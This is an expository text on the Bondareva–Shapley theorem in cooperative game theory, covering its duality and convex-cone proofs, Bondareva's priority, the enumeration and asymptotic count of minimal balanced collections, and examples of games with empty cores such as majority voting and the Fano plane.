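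When m = v(N), the core vectors are exactly the optimal solutions of the primal. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026) therefore says that the theorem "fully" characterises the core, because it gives an exact condition for the core to be nonempty and a linear program whose optimal solutions match the core vectors one to one. That paper and Bartl and Pintér's *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022) both call the program for payments the dual. The naming does not affect the mathematics, because the dual of the dual is the original program.

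Step 4 requires an optimal solution to exist. Payoff vectors with totals arbitrarily close to m are not enough, which is one reason games with infinitely many players need separate treatment.

### Both programs for the contractors

Each balanced sum of the contractors' game is a lower bound on the money needed to satisfy every coalition. When v(N) = 85, the highest bound from a partition is 85, given by N itself, while the three pairs, each weighted ½, give ½·80 + ½·60 + ½·40 = 90.

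The vector (50, 30, 10) pays the pairs exactly 80, 60 and 40 and totals 90, so the lower bound of 90 cannot be raised, and 90 is the least sufficient total. The contractors have only 85, so the core is empty. Every partition satisfies its inequality, so only the overlapping pairs show that 85 is too little.

| v(N) | Least sufficient total | Payments that reach it | Weights that prove it | Core |
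|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 90 | (50, 30, 10) | ½ on each pair | empty |
| 90 | 90 | (50, 30, 10) | ½ on each pair, or 1 on N | nonempty |
| 100 | 100 | any core vector, such as (55, 30, 15) | 1 on N | nonempty |

Optimal weights also restrict the payments. Suppose that x is an optimal solution of the primal and λ_S are optimal weights. Since the two programs have the same value,

Σ λ_S (x(S) − v(S)) = x(N) − Σ λ_S v(S) = 0.

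No term on the left is negative, so every term is zero, and each coalition with positive weight receives exactly its worth. This property is called complementary slackness. When v(N) = 90, the contractors' payoffs must satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 80, x₁ + x₃ = 60 and x₂ + x₃ = 40, and the only solution is (50, 30, 10).

In the Dehez and Pacini example with v(N) = 91, the largest balanced sum comes from {1, 23}. This gives only two equations, x₁ = 25 and x₂ + x₃ = 66, so the core can be a segment rather than a single point.

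The weight λ_S is also the rate at which the least sufficient total rises with v(S), as long as the same weights remain optimal. For example, if v(12) rises from 80 to 82, the least sufficient total rises by half as much, from 90 to 91, and the payments that reach it become (51, 31, 9).

### Two kinds of certificate

Every game has either a core vector or a set of balancing weights whose balanced sum exceeds v(N), but never both. Each is a certificate that can be checked without solving a linear program. For v(N) = 100, the vector (55, 30, 15) proves that the core is nonempty. For v(N) = 85, weight ½ on each pair proves that the core is empty, because the payments would have to total at least 90 and also exactly 85.

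A certificate that the core is empty is easier to check than a core vector. A core vector has only n numbers, but checking it means comparing x(S) with v(S) for every coalition S, and twenty players form more than a million coalitions. A proof of emptiness needs at most n coalitions, because the dual always has an optimal solution with at most n positive weights. With twenty players, checking it takes at most twenty weights and twenty worths, plus the worth of N. Proving that a large game has a nonempty core usually requires an argument that covers all coalitions at once.

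The number of coalitions also limits the theorem as a computational tool. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (Vazirani, 2023) argues that the theorem had no useful consequences for algorithms, because the program behind it has a variable for every coalition and does not exploit any special structure in the game, such as a network connecting the players. The criticism is fair for games with a short description, where a few hundred numbers determine the worths of an enormous number of coalitions. It is weaker when the worths are given as an explicit list, since that list is already as long as the program.

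### Shapley's proof with convex cones

Bludov and Musin report that Bondareva derived the theorem from linear programming duality, while Shapley gave a short proof with convex cones. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every linear combination of its members with nonnegative coefficients. The main tool is the separation theorem: if a point lies outside a closed convex set, some hyperplane has the point strictly on one side and none of the set on that side. For a closed convex cone, the hyperplane can be chosen to pass through the origin.

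The following version of the argument uses a cone that Bartl and Pintér define. Represent each coalition S by the vector (e_S, v(S)), which has n + 1 coordinates. In the contractors' game, the pair 12 becomes (1, 1, 0, 80). Let K be the set of all linear combinations of these vectors in which only N may have a negative coefficient. Let q = (0, …, 0, 1), which has a 0 for every player and a 1 in the money coordinate.

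The vector q lies in K exactly when the game is not balanced. Suppose the weighted sum of the coalitions' values is v(N) + d for some balancing weights, with d > 0. Subtracting the vector of N from the weighted sum of the coalitions' vectors gives (0, …, 0, d), and dividing by d gives q. For the contractors with v(N) = 85, subtracting the vector of N from half the sum of the pairs' vectors gives (0, 0, 0, 5).

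Conversely, suppose that q is a sum of the permitted kind. If the coefficient of N were not negative, the players' coordinates could be zero only if every coefficient were zero, which is impossible because q is nonzero. The coefficient of N is therefore −μ for some μ > 0. Dividing the other coefficients by μ gives balancing weights for which the weighted sum of coalition values is v(N) + 1/μ. This exceeds v(N), so the game is not balanced.

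Now suppose that the game is balanced, so that q is not in K. Finitely many vectors generate K, which makes it closed, and the separation theorem applies. It provides numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

- a(S) + b·v(S) ≥ 0 for every coalition S
- a(N) + b·v(N) = 0, because K contains both the vector of N and its negative
- b < 0, because q lies strictly on the other side.

Dividing all the numbers by −b turns b into −1. The conditions become a(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition and a(N) = v(N), so a is a core vector.

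A core vector therefore defines a hyperplane that separates q from K. In the contractors' game with v(N) = 90, the hyperplane has coefficients (50, 30, 10, −1). Their inner product with the vectors of the three pairs and of N is 0. With the vectors of the single players it is 50, 30 and 10, and with q it is −1.

Both proofs rest on the separation theorem, which the cone proof applies directly. The duality proof depends on it indirectly, because the usual proof of the duality theorem uses Farkas' lemma, the separation theorem for finitely generated cones. Vazirani accordingly describes the Bondareva–Shapley theorem as a consequence of Farkas' lemma. Both proofs need K to be closed, which can fail when there are infinitely many coalitions.

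Schmeidler's proof builds the core vector gradually and is closely related to the Hahn–Banach theorem, the counterpart of the separation theorem in infinitely many dimensions. For a finite game, this means fixing the payments one player at a time. In the contractors' game with v(N) = 100, the pair 23 must receive at least 40, so player 1 can receive at most 60. The pairs 12 and 13 must receive at least 140 in total, and their total is x(N) + x₁ = 100 + x₁, so player 1 must receive at least 40. Any payment to player 1 from 40 to 60 can be extended to a core vector. If player 1 receives 50, similar limits require player 2 to receive between 30 and 40. Choosing 35 leaves 15 for player 3, and (50, 35, 15) is in the core.

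Balancedness guarantees that the lower limit does not exceed the upper limit at any stage. When v(N) = 85, the method fails immediately because player 1 must receive at least 55 but can receive at most 45.

### History and priority

Olga Bondareva proved the theorem as a doctoral student in Leningrad. She published a short note, *The theory of the core of an n-person game*, in the journal of Leningrad University in 1962, and a longer paper on applications of linear programming to cooperative games in *Problemy Kibernetiki* in 1963. According to *Bondareva, Olga (1937–1991)* (Wooders, 2018), she completed her doctorate in 1963 with a thesis on the core, partly under the supervision of Nikolai Vorob'ev, who led the Leningrad group that introduced game theory to Soviet mathematics. Her method, linear programming, was also partly Soviet in origin, since Leonid Kantorovich was one of its founders.

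Shapley presented his result in a RAND Corporation memorandum in June 1965 and published it in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly* in 1967. RAND describes the memorandum as establishing a "direct correspondence" between balanced sets of coalitions and the conditions for a game to have a core. Western game theorists at first knew only Shapley's version. In June 1967, Schmeidler credited the theorem to Shapley alone, citing the RAND memorandum.

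This changed in 1968, when Princeton University's Econometric Research Program issued English translations of Soviet papers on game theory, including both of Bondareva's. Driessen, van der Laan and colleagues write in *Russian Contributions to Game Theory and Equilibrium Theory* that researchers abroad learned of her priority from this collection. In December 1968, Shapley and Shubik listed her 1963 paper, under its Russian title, in the references of *On Market Games*.

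Driessen and colleagues put Bondareva five years ahead of Shapley, the interval between her 1962 note and his 1967 article. Her 1963 paper also came two years before his memorandum. Shapley acknowledged that she was first.

Bondareva kept working on cooperative games in Leningrad, but Wooders reports that the authorities barred her from teaching from 1973 to 1989 because she had sympathised with a student who wanted to emigrate to Israel. She became active internationally once Soviet citizens could travel more freely, and died after a traffic accident in December 1991.

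## Minimal balanced collections: which inequalities must be checked

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem requires one inequality for every choice of balancing weights, and even the single collection {1, 2, 3, 12} allows infinitely many choices. But a finite list of inequalities implies all the others. These come from the minimal balanced collections, which are those that contain no smaller balanced collection. The collection {12, 13, 23} is minimal because no one or two of its coalitions form a balanced collection. The collection {1, 2, 3, 12} is not minimal because it contains both {1, 2, 3} and {12, 3}.

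### Unique weights and at most n coalitions

A minimal balanced collection has at most n coalitions and only one set of balancing weights, because the vectors e_S of its coalitions are linearly independent. At most n vectors with n coordinates can be independent. If the collection had two different sets of weights, subtracting one from the other would give coefficients, not all zero, that combine the vectors into the zero vector, which contradicts independence.

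Bludov and Zuev prove the independence by contradiction. Let λ_S be balancing weights of a minimal balanced collection.

1. Suppose the vectors are dependent. Then there are numbers c_S, not all zero, with Σ c_S e_S = 0. Changing all the signs if necessary, we can assume that at least one c_S is negative.
2. Replace each weight λ_S by λ_S + t·c_S. Every player's weights still add up to 1, whatever t is.
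3. Increase t from 0 until a weight first reaches 0. No weight is negative at that moment.
4. The coalitions that still have positive weight form a smaller balanced collection, which contradicts minimality.

In {1, 2, 3, 12}, the dependence is e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂ = 0. Adding t times its coefficients to the weights ½, ½, 1 and ½ removes the coalition 12 at t = ½, which leaves {1, 2, 3}. At t = −½ it removes {1} and {2}, which leaves {12, 3}.

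Conversely, a balanced collection with unique weights is minimal. If it contained a smaller balanced collection, we could give the coalitions missing from the smaller one a weight of zero, then average the smaller collection's weights with the original weights. The average would be a second set of balancing weights for the original collection.

A minimal balanced collection with exactly n coalitions also determines the payments when its balanced sum is the largest. By complementary slackness, if the players receive the smallest total that gives every coalition at least its worth, each coalition in the collection receives exactly its worth, which gives n independent equations for n payments. The contractors' three pairs determined the vector (50, 30, 10) in this way. In the Dehez and Pacini example, the collection {1, 23} gave only two equations for three payments and left a line segment of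 possible payment vectors.

### Corner points of the polytope of weights

We can write a choice of weights as a list of 2ⁿ − 1 nonnegative numbers, one per coalition, with zeros for coalitions outside the collection. The lists that satisfy the balancing condition form a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. It is bounded because no weight can exceed 1. For three players, the lists have seven entries and satisfy three equations, so the polytope is four-dimensional.

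A corner point of a polytope is a point that is not halfway between two other points of the polytope. The corner points of the polytope of weights are exactly the weights of the minimal balanced collections. To see this, take any point λ in this polytope and consider the coalitions to which it gives positive weight.

- If their vectors are dependent, with Σ c_S e_S = 0, then λ + εc and λ − εc are both in the polytope for a small enough ε. The point λ is halfway between them, so it is not a corner.
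- If their vectors are independent, suppose that λ is halfway between two points y and z of the polytope. Neither has negative entries, so both are zero wherever λ is zero. They are then weights on the same independent vectors, which forces y = z. Hence λ is a corner.

The coalitions with positive weight at a corner point have linearly independent vectors, so only one set of weights balances them and they form a minimal balanced collection. Conversely, the vectors of a minimal balanced collection are linearly independent, so its weights are a corner point.

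Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. For example, in a three-player game, giving weight ⅓ to each single player and each pair is balanced. These weights are the plain average of the weights of {1, 23}, {2, 13} and {3, 12}. They are also a mixture of one third {1, 2, 3} and two thirds {12, 13, 23}, so a point can be written as an average of corners in more than one way.

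The balanced sum is a linear function of the weights, so it averages in the same way. In the contractors' game, the weights of ⅓ give a balanced sum of (80 + 60 + 40)/3 = 60. The three partitions have sums of 40, 60 and 80, which average 60. The other mixture gives one third of 0 plus two thirds of 90, which is also 60. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if no sum at a corner exceeds v(N), no balanced sum does. There are finitely many corners, because each corresponds to a different set of coalitions.

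### The sharp form of the theorem

**Theorem.** A game (N, v) has a nonempty core if and only if Σ_{S∈B} λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every minimal balanced collection B, where the λ_S are the unique balancing weights of B. Only the inequality for B = {N} is redundant.

Laplace Mermoud and colleagues state the theorem in this form, and *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* calls it the sharp Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The inequality for {N} is v(N) ≤ v(N), which is always true. For every other minimal balanced collection B, there is a game that violates the inequality of B and satisfies all the rest:

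1. Give every coalition in B the worth 0, and give N the worth −1. The balanced sum of B is 0, which exceeds −1.
2. Give every remaining coalition the worth −M, for a large number M.
3. Let B′ be any other minimal balanced collection except {N}. It does not contain N, since {N} is balanced by itself. It also contains a coalition outside B, because otherwise B would contain a smaller balanced collection. That coalition contributes −M times its weight, so the balanced sum of B′ is below −1 if M is large enough.

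For the three pairs, M = 1 is enough. Adding 10 per member to every coalition's worth makes the numbers positive without changing which inequalities hold. Each player then earns 9 alone, each pair earns 20, and v(N) = 29. The three single players sum to 27, and each pair plus the remaining player sums to 29, so neither exceeds v(N). Only the three pairs, each weighted ½, exceed it, because they sum to 30.

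Without any assumption about the game, therefore, the list cannot be shortened. It can be shortened for superadditive games. Suppose a balanced collection contains two coalitions S and T with no member in common. Take the smaller of their two weights away from both and give it to S ∪ T. Every player's total remains 1, and the balanced sum does not fall. For example, two steps turn {12, 13, 23, 4} into {124, 134, 23}, and the corresponding inequalities are

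v(12) + v(13) + v(23) + 2v(4) ≤ v(124) + v(134) + v(23) ≤ 2v(N).

If the weights are multiples of 1/d, each step lowers their sum by at least 1/d. The sum cannot fall below 1, so the process ends. For a superadditive game, it is therefore enough to check minimal balanced collections in which every two coalitions overlap. With three players, this leaves only the collection of all three two-player coalitions.

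### Three and four players

For three players there are six minimal balanced collections:

{123}, {12, 3}, {13, 2}, {23, 1}, {1, 2, 3} and {12, 13, 23}.

To see that the list is complete, consider a minimal balanced collection that is not a partition and suppose that it contains the pair 12. Some coalition must contain player 3. It cannot be {3}, because {12, 3} is balanced, so it is 13 or 23. Suppose it is 13. Player 1 cannot belong to every coalition, so the collection also contains {2}, {3} or 23. But {2} would form a partition with 13, and {3} would form one with 12, so the collection contains 23 and is therefore {12, 13, 23}. The other choices of pairs give the same collection.

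With four players there are 42. A game from Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, shows how to use them. Four companies estimate the profits that each group of them could make:

- alone, 32, 25, 27 and 16
- in pairs, 46 for 12, 46 for 13, 38 for 14, 49 for 23, 26 for 24 and 54 for 34
- in threes, 95 for 123, 79 for 124, 64 for 134 and 88 for 234
- all together, 100.

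The table groups the 42 collections by type, where collections of the same type differ only in how the players are numbered. The last column gives the largest balanced sum among each type's collections for the four companies.

| Example of the type | Weights | Number of collections | Largest balanced sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1234} | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| {123, 4} | 1, 1 | 4 | 120 |
| {12, 34} | 1, 1 | 3 | 100 |
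| {12, 3, 4} | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 111 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| {123, 124, 34} | ½, ½, ½ | 6 | 114 |
| {12, 13, 23, 4} | ½, ½, ½, 1 | 4 | 96.5 |
| {123, 14, 24, 3} | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 12 | 107 |
| {123, 14, 24, 34} | ⅔, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 4 | 102.67 |
| {123, 124, 134, 234} | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 108.67 |

The first five rows cover the 15 partitions, and the other five types contain 27 collections. The largest balanced sum is 120, from {234, 1}, where company 1 works alone and the others work together. The companies would need 120 to satisfy every group, but they have only 100, so the core is empty. The payments (32, 30, 38, 20) would satisfy every group and add up to 120. Of the 41 nontrivial inequalities, 15 fail, though one failure would be enough to prove the core is empty.

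This game is not superadditive, since coalition 234 and company 1 earn more separately than all four companies earn together. For a superadditive game with four players, only the 11 minimal balanced collections of types {123, 124, 34}, {123, 14, 24, 34} and {123, 124, 134, 234} need checking.

For any minimal balanced collection other than {N}, the complements of its coalitions also form a minimal balanced collection. Taking complements leaves a partition into two coalitions unchanged, but all larger minimal collections come in pairs. With four players, for example, the four single-player coalitions pair with the four three-player coalitions. In *Asymptotic of Betti numbers of the resonance arrangement*, Zuev and Bludov (2026) use these pairs to study the geometry of hyperplanes.

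The possible weights in a minimal balanced collection depend only on the number of coalitions, m. We can choose m players whose balancing equations determine the weights. Restricting the coalitions to those players gives a minimal balanced collection of m coalitions on m players, with the same weights. A minimal balanced collection of four coalitions therefore has one of the five sets of weights in the table, however many players the game has.

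A minimal balanced collection of three coalitions is either a partition of the players or the complements of the three coalitions in a partition. Bludov and Zuev count 3ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1 of these collections, which is twice the number of partitions of n players into three groups. For four players, six partitions such as {12, 3, 4} and six collections of complements such as {123, 124, 34} give a total of 12.

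### Adding one player at a time

In 1965, Bezalel Peleg published a method that produces all minimal balanced collections for n + 1 players from those for n players. The new player can enter an existing collection in four ways. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues turned the method into a computer program.

1. **The player joins coalitions whose weights add up to 1.** The other coalitions and all the weights stay the same. If player 4 joins 12 and 13 in {12, 13, 23}, the result is {124, 134, 23}.
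2. **The player joins coalitions whose weights add up to less than 1 and is alone for the rest.** If player 4 joins only 12, the result is {124, 13, 23, 4}, where {4} has weight ½. If player 4 joins no coalition, the result is {12, 13, 23, 4}.
3. **The player joins coalitions whose weights add up to less than 1 and splits another coalition to make up the rest.** The split coalition must have more weight than the player still needs. In {12, 13, 14, 234}, with weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔, player 5 can join 12 and 13 and then needs another ⅓. Splitting 234 into 2345 and 234, with weight ⅓ each, gives {125, 135, 14, 234, 2345}, where every weight is ⅓. None of the collections for three or four players arises in this way.
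4. **The player joins a mixture of two minimal balanced collections.** The vectors of the coalitions in the two collections must satisfy exactly one linear relation, up to scaling.

For example, take the collections {123} and {1, 2, 3}. The only linear relation among their indicator vectors is e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = e₁₂₃. If {123} has weight t and each single player has weight 1 − t, the weights of the coalitions containing each player add up to 1 for every t between 0 and 1. Now add player 4 to each of the three single-player coalitions. The weights of the coalitions containing player 4 add up to 3(1 − t), which equals 1 only when t = ⅔. The resulting collection is {123, 14, 24, 34}, with weights ⅔, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. It is minimal because these weights are unique.

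To show that the method finds every minimal balanced collection, Laplace Mermoud and colleagues reverse it. They remove the new player from every coalition of a minimal balanced collection, which leaves a balanced collection on the old players. If the resulting collection is minimal, the original came from one of the first three constructions. Otherwise, its vectors have exactly one linear relation among them, because removing one player's equation can create at most one. The possible weights then form a line segment whose endpoints are the weights of two minimal balanced collections, and mixing these two gives back the original.

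The method starts from the two minimal balanced collections for two players, {12} and {1, 2}. Adding player 3 to coalitions of total weight 1 gives {123}, {13, 2} and {1, 23}. Adding player 3 as a separate coalition gives {12, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The last collection, {13, 23, 12}, comes from combining {1, 2} and {12} with weight 1/2 each and adding player 3 to {1} and {2}. These are the six minimal balanced collections for three players.

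### How many there are

Before this program, the number of minimal balanced collections was available only for up to four players. The table gives the counts Laplace Mermoud and colleagues obtained for up to seven players, with the number of partitions for comparison.

| Players | Partitions | Minimal balanced collections | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | under 0.01 s |
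| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.01 s |
| 4 | 15 | 42 | 0.03 s |
| 5 | 52 | 1,292 | 1.05 s |
| 6 | 203 | 200,214 | 4 min 4 s |
| 7 | 877 | 132,422,036 | 63 h |

They added the sequence to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as *A355042*, which ends at seven players. They also tried listing the corner points of the polytope directly with a general algorithm by David Avis and Komei Fukuda. For six players this took 1,764 seconds, about seven times as long as Peleg's method.

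*Combinatorics on Social Configurations* looks for a faster way to find minimal balanced collections by exchanging the roles of players and coalitions. It is difficult to add a player to the regular hypergraph of a balanced collection while keeping the hypergraph regular. After the exchange, each player is a set of coalitions, and all these sets have the same size, so adding a player only requires adding another set of that size. The paper leaves open how to pick out the minimal collections.

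Although nobody has an exact count for eight players, the growth rate has a simple formula. If Bₙ is the number of minimal balanced collections for n players, then

Bₙ ≈ 2^(n² − n + 1) / n!,

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as n grows. The proof counts matrices of zeros and ones.

1. **Turn collections into matrices.** Write a collection of n coalitions as an n × n matrix M, with one row per player and one column per coalition. An entry is 1 if the player belongs to the coalition. The collection is minimal balanced exactly when M is invertible and the solution λ of Mλ = e_N has only positive entries. Each collection gives n! matrices, one for each order of the columns.
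2. **Group the matrices.** Put two matrices in the same group if one turns into the other when we replace some of its coalitions by their complements. Each group has 2ⁿ matrices, and there are 2^(n²) matrices altogether, so there are 2^(n² − n) groups.
3. **Find the positive solutions in each group.** If M is invertible and no entry of λ is zero, exactly two matrices in its group have positive weights. We get one by complementing the coalitions with negative weights, and the other by complementing those with positive weights. For example, the equations for {1, 12, 13} give the weights −1, 1 and 1. Complementing {1} gives {23, 12, 13}, and complementing 12 and 13 gives {1, 3, 2}. Both are minimal balanced collections.
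4. **Show that almost every group is of this kind.** Konstantin Tikhomirov proved in 2020 that a random n × n matrix of zeros and ones fails to be invertible with a probability that shrinks roughly like 1/2ⁿ. An entry of λ is zero only if replacing the matching column by ones makes the matrix non-invertible, and this has a similarly small probability. Almost all groups therefore contribute two matrices, which gives about 2^(n² − n + 1) matrices and, after division by n!, the formula.
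5. **Discard the smaller collections.** Collections with fewer than n coalitions make up a vanishing share of the total. The share with exactly n coalitions is 22 of 42 for four players, 976 of 1,292 for five and 179,312 of 200,214 for six.

Two groups reached the formula independently. In November 2025, Bludov and Zuev proved in *Combinatorics of Minimal Balanced Collections* that Bₙ lies between 0.288 · 2^((n−1)²)/n! and 120 · 2^(n² − n)/n!. The ratio between these bounds grows like 2ⁿ, so the bounds did not settle the growth rate. In January 2026, Garcia-Segador and colleagues obtained the formula by changing the signs of columns in matrices with entries 1 and −1, which amounts to complementing coalitions. Bludov and Zuev then used Tikhomirov's theorem to close the gap between their bounds.

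The formula is a poor estimate for small numbers of players. For seven players it gives about 1.7 billion, 13 times the true count, partly because small matrices often fail the conditions in step 3. The counts imply that fewer than one in twelve 7 × 7 matrices of zeros and ones are invertible with no zero weight.

For eight players, the formula gives about 3.6 trillion minimal balanced collections. If that is again 13 times too high, the true number is about 270 billion. Bludov and Zuev also prove a lower bound for every n, which is 3.6 billion for eight players. The program of Laplace Mermoud and colleagues took about 1.7 milliseconds per collection for seven players. At that speed, 3.6 billion collections would take 71 days and 270 billion about 15 years.

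### Testing a game with a stored list

If the worths of all coalitions are known, there are two ways to check whether the core is nonempty. One is to solve a linear program, with n unknown payments and 2ⁿ − 1 constraints, for the smallest total payment that gives every coalition at least its worth. The other is to generate the minimal balanced collections with their weights and check the inequality for each one. These collections and weights depend only on the number of players, so the list can be stored and reused for every game of that size.

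For six players, the linear program has 6 unknowns and 63 constraints, while the list has 200,213 nontrivial inequalities. But each inequality requires at most six multiplications and a comparison with v(N), and the check can stop at the first failure.

Laplace Mermoud and colleagues compared checking the list of inequalities with solving a linear program on 5,000 random six-player games. They drew the worth of every coalition except N at random between 0 and 5 and set v(N) = 50. An equal split pays each player 8.33, more than any smaller coalition is worth, so every game has a nonempty core. No inequality fails in such games, so the test must go through the whole list, which is its worst case. They wrote both tests in Python, ran them on the same computer, and solved the linear programs with the revised simplex method. Checking the list took 0.96 seconds for all 5,000 games, and solving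 the linear programs took 24.85 seconds.

The 0.96 seconds do not include the time needed to generate the list, which took 43 seconds in a separate six-player example on the same type of computer. With that time included, the list would have taken about 44 seconds for the 5,000 games, longer than the linear programs. Using the list saves just under 5 milliseconds per game, so it takes less time overall only after about 9,000 games. A linear programming solver written in a faster language could narrow or reverse the difference.

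The advantage is greater when a single game requires many tests. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues call a coalition S exact if some core vector gives it exactly v(S). If the core is nonempty, they test S by raising the worth of the coalition of players outside S to v(N) − v(S) and checking whether the new game is balanced. In the contractors' game with v(N) = 100, testing player 3 means raising v(12) from 80 to 100. The pairs' balanced sum becomes ½(100 + 60 + 40) = 100, which does not exceed v(N), and the core vector (60, 40, 0) gives player 3 nothing. Testing player 1 means raising v(23) to 100. The balanced sum becomes 120, so no core vector gives player 1 zero. In a six-player game, testing every coalition smaller than N takes 62 checks, all with the same list of minimal balanced collections.

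The coalitions that receive exactly their worth in every core vector are the members of the minimal balanced collections whose balanced sum equals v(N). In the Dehez and Pacini example with v(N) = 91, these are N itself and the coalitions 1 and 23.

Checking the whole list without finding a violation proves that the core is nonempty, but only solving the linear program also produces a core vector. The linear program also remains usable for larger games. With eight players it has only 255 constraints, while the list would have billions of entries. With twenty players it has about a million constraints, while the formula gives roughly 10⁹⁶ minimal balanced collections. Games whose worths follow from a network or a short formula can be tested much faster than by either method.

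## Games that fail the condition

When a violated inequality proves that the core is empty, the coalitions in that inequality are the ones in conflict, because together they need more money than the grand coalition earns.

### Three-player majority

Three players divide 1 unit of money by majority vote. A single player is worth 0, while every pair and the grand coalition are worth 1. The three pairs, each with weight ½, have a balanced sum of 3/2, which exceeds v(N) = 1, so the core is empty. No partition has a balanced sum above 1, so this is the only inequality that fails. Multiplying every worth by 3 gives the game that Shapley and Shubik used to show that a stable set can exist when the core is empty.

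Suppose players 1 and 2 agree on the division (0.6, 0.4, 0).

1. Player 3 gets nothing and offers player 2 the division (0, 0.6, 0.4), which both prefer.
2. Player 1 now gets nothing and offers player 3 the division (0.4, 0, 0.6), which both prefer.
3. Player 2 now gets nothing and offers player 1 the division (0.6, 0.4, 0), which both prefer and which is where they started.

Suppose three players have 1 to divide, and any two of them can earn 1 without the third. No division is stable. Some player always receives a positive amount, so the other two receive less than 1 in total and can both gain by forming a pair. Robert Aumann's *Lectures on Game Theory* (1976) uses the same threat to explain why two partners tend to split equally, because a partner who is offered less than ½ can go to the third player instead.

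In 1994, Motty Perry and Philip Reny published a model of bidding with explicit offers, which Manea (2017) describes in *Cooperative Games*. At any moment a player may propose a coalition and a division of its worth, accept the current proposal, stay quiet or leave. A proposal becomes binding once every member of its coalition accepts it, but a later proposal that includes the whole coalition can replace it. Perry and Reny considered equilibria in which each player's strategy depends only on who is still present and which proposals are current or binding, and proved that every such equilibrium leads to a core vector. The majority game has no core vector, so it has no equilibrium of this kind.

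Real players would not necessarily bid forever. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in their textbook chapter *The Core*, point out that the core treats a coalition's departure as final, although it may provoke further departures. In the cycle above, player 2 might refuse player 3's offer of 0.6 because the next offer would leave player 2 with nothing. An empty core means that every division is open to a better offer, but not that anyone will accept it.

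Osborne and Rubinstein also consider the game in which a pair can earn α instead of 1. The balanced sum is then 3α/2, so the core is nonempty exactly when α ≤ 2/3. At α = 2/3 the core contains only the equal split. At α = 0.7 it is empty, although a pair earns 0.3 less than all three players together.

### Simple games and veto players

In a simple game every coalition is worth either 1 or 0, and the grand coalition is worth 1. A coalition worth 1 is called winning. Simple games model committees and parliaments, where a group either has the votes to decide or does not. A veto player belongs to every winning coalition.

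**Theorem.** A simple game has a nonempty core if and only if it has a veto player.

If there are veto players, the core contains every payoff vector that divides the 1 unit among them in nonnegative amounts and gives everyone else 0. Every winning coalition contains all the veto players, so it receives its full worth of 1. A losing coalition is worth 0, and no payoff is negative, so it also receives at least its worth.

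Now suppose that there is no veto player, and that a winning coalition still wins when more players join it. For each player i, some winning coalition excludes i, so N∖{i}, which contains that coalition, also wins. Each player belongs to n − 1 of the n coalitions N∖{i}, so weights of 1/(n − 1) balance them. The weighted sum of their values is n/(n − 1), which exceeds the grand coalition's value of 1, so the core is empty.

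Under Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, a winning coalition can become a losing one when players join, so the proof needs a small change. For each player i, choose a winning coalition Wᵢ that excludes i and give it weight 1/(n − 1), adding the weights if the same coalition is chosen for several players. Each player j is missing from at least one of the n chosen coalitions, so the weights of those that contain j add up to at most 1. The remaining weight goes to the coalition {j}. The resulting collection is balanced, and its weighted sum of worths is at least n/(n − 1) because no single player is worth less than 0.

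The theorem also determines the whole core when veto players exist. If player i is not a veto player, some winning coalition excludes i. That coalition must receive the entire unit, which leaves 0 for i. The core therefore consists of all nonnegative divisions of the unit among the veto players.

The United Nations Security Council can be modeled as a simple game in which a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and each of the five permanent members can block it. The core consists of every division of the total value among the permanent members. It gives the ten elected members nothing because, although any decision needs at least four of them, no particular one is necessary.

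The market with one buyer and two sellers in Aumann's lectures has an equally one-sided core. Player 1, the buyer, can trade with either seller, so v(12) = v(13) = v(N) = 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. The buyer is the only veto player, and the core is the single point (1, 0, 0). Aumann interprets the sellers' zero payoffs as the result of cutthroat competition between them.

This core becomes empty as soon as v(23) is positive, because the inequality for the three pairs, ½(1 + 1 + v(23)) ≤ 1, then fails. If the sellers could earn even 0.01 together, they would reject (1, 0, 0), but any payment to a seller lets the buyer and the other seller do better as a pair.

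Under majority rule with an odd number of players, at least three, nobody is a veto player, so the core is empty. The same holds for some games in which one player is much stronger than the others. Aumann considers a parliament in which one party has 1/3 of the votes and three parties have 2/9 each. The large party and any one smaller party have a majority, with 5/9 of the votes. The three smaller parties together have 6/9, so they have a majority without the large party.

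Osborne and Rubinstein's example *My aunt and I* has the same winning coalitions. Player 1, the aunt, wins with any single partner, and players 2 ("I"), 3 and 4 win together. The coalitions N∖{i} give a balanced sum of 4/3, while {12, 13, 14, 234}, with weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔, gives 5/3. No balanced sum is higher, because the payments (⅔, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) total 5/3 and give every coalition at least its worth.

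Aumann used the example to ask why Israel's Labor Party, with about a third of the votes, had held all four major ministries since the founding of the state. The core is empty, so it cannot explain this. The Shapley value, which averages each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join, gives the large party half of the unit.

### The Fano plane

The Fano plane is a geometry with seven points and seven lines. Each line contains three points, each point lies on three lines, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Scientific American's *A Few of My Favorite Spaces* describes it as the smallest possible projective plane. With the points numbered from 1 to 7, the lines are

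124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 and 137.

A finite projective plane defines a game in which the players are the points and a coalition wins if it contains a line. Two disjoint coalitions cannot both win, because any two lines share a point. No point lies on every line, so the game has no veto player and its core is empty.

Each player lies on three lines, so weights of ⅓ balance the seven lines, and their balanced sum is 7/3. Paying every player ⅓ gives each line exactly 1 and also totals 7/3, so this is the smallest total that satisfies every coalition. It is more than twice what the players have. The coalitions N∖{i} also prove that the core is empty, but their balanced sum is only 7/6. This understates the shortfall because it counts six players for each win, when the three on a line are enough.

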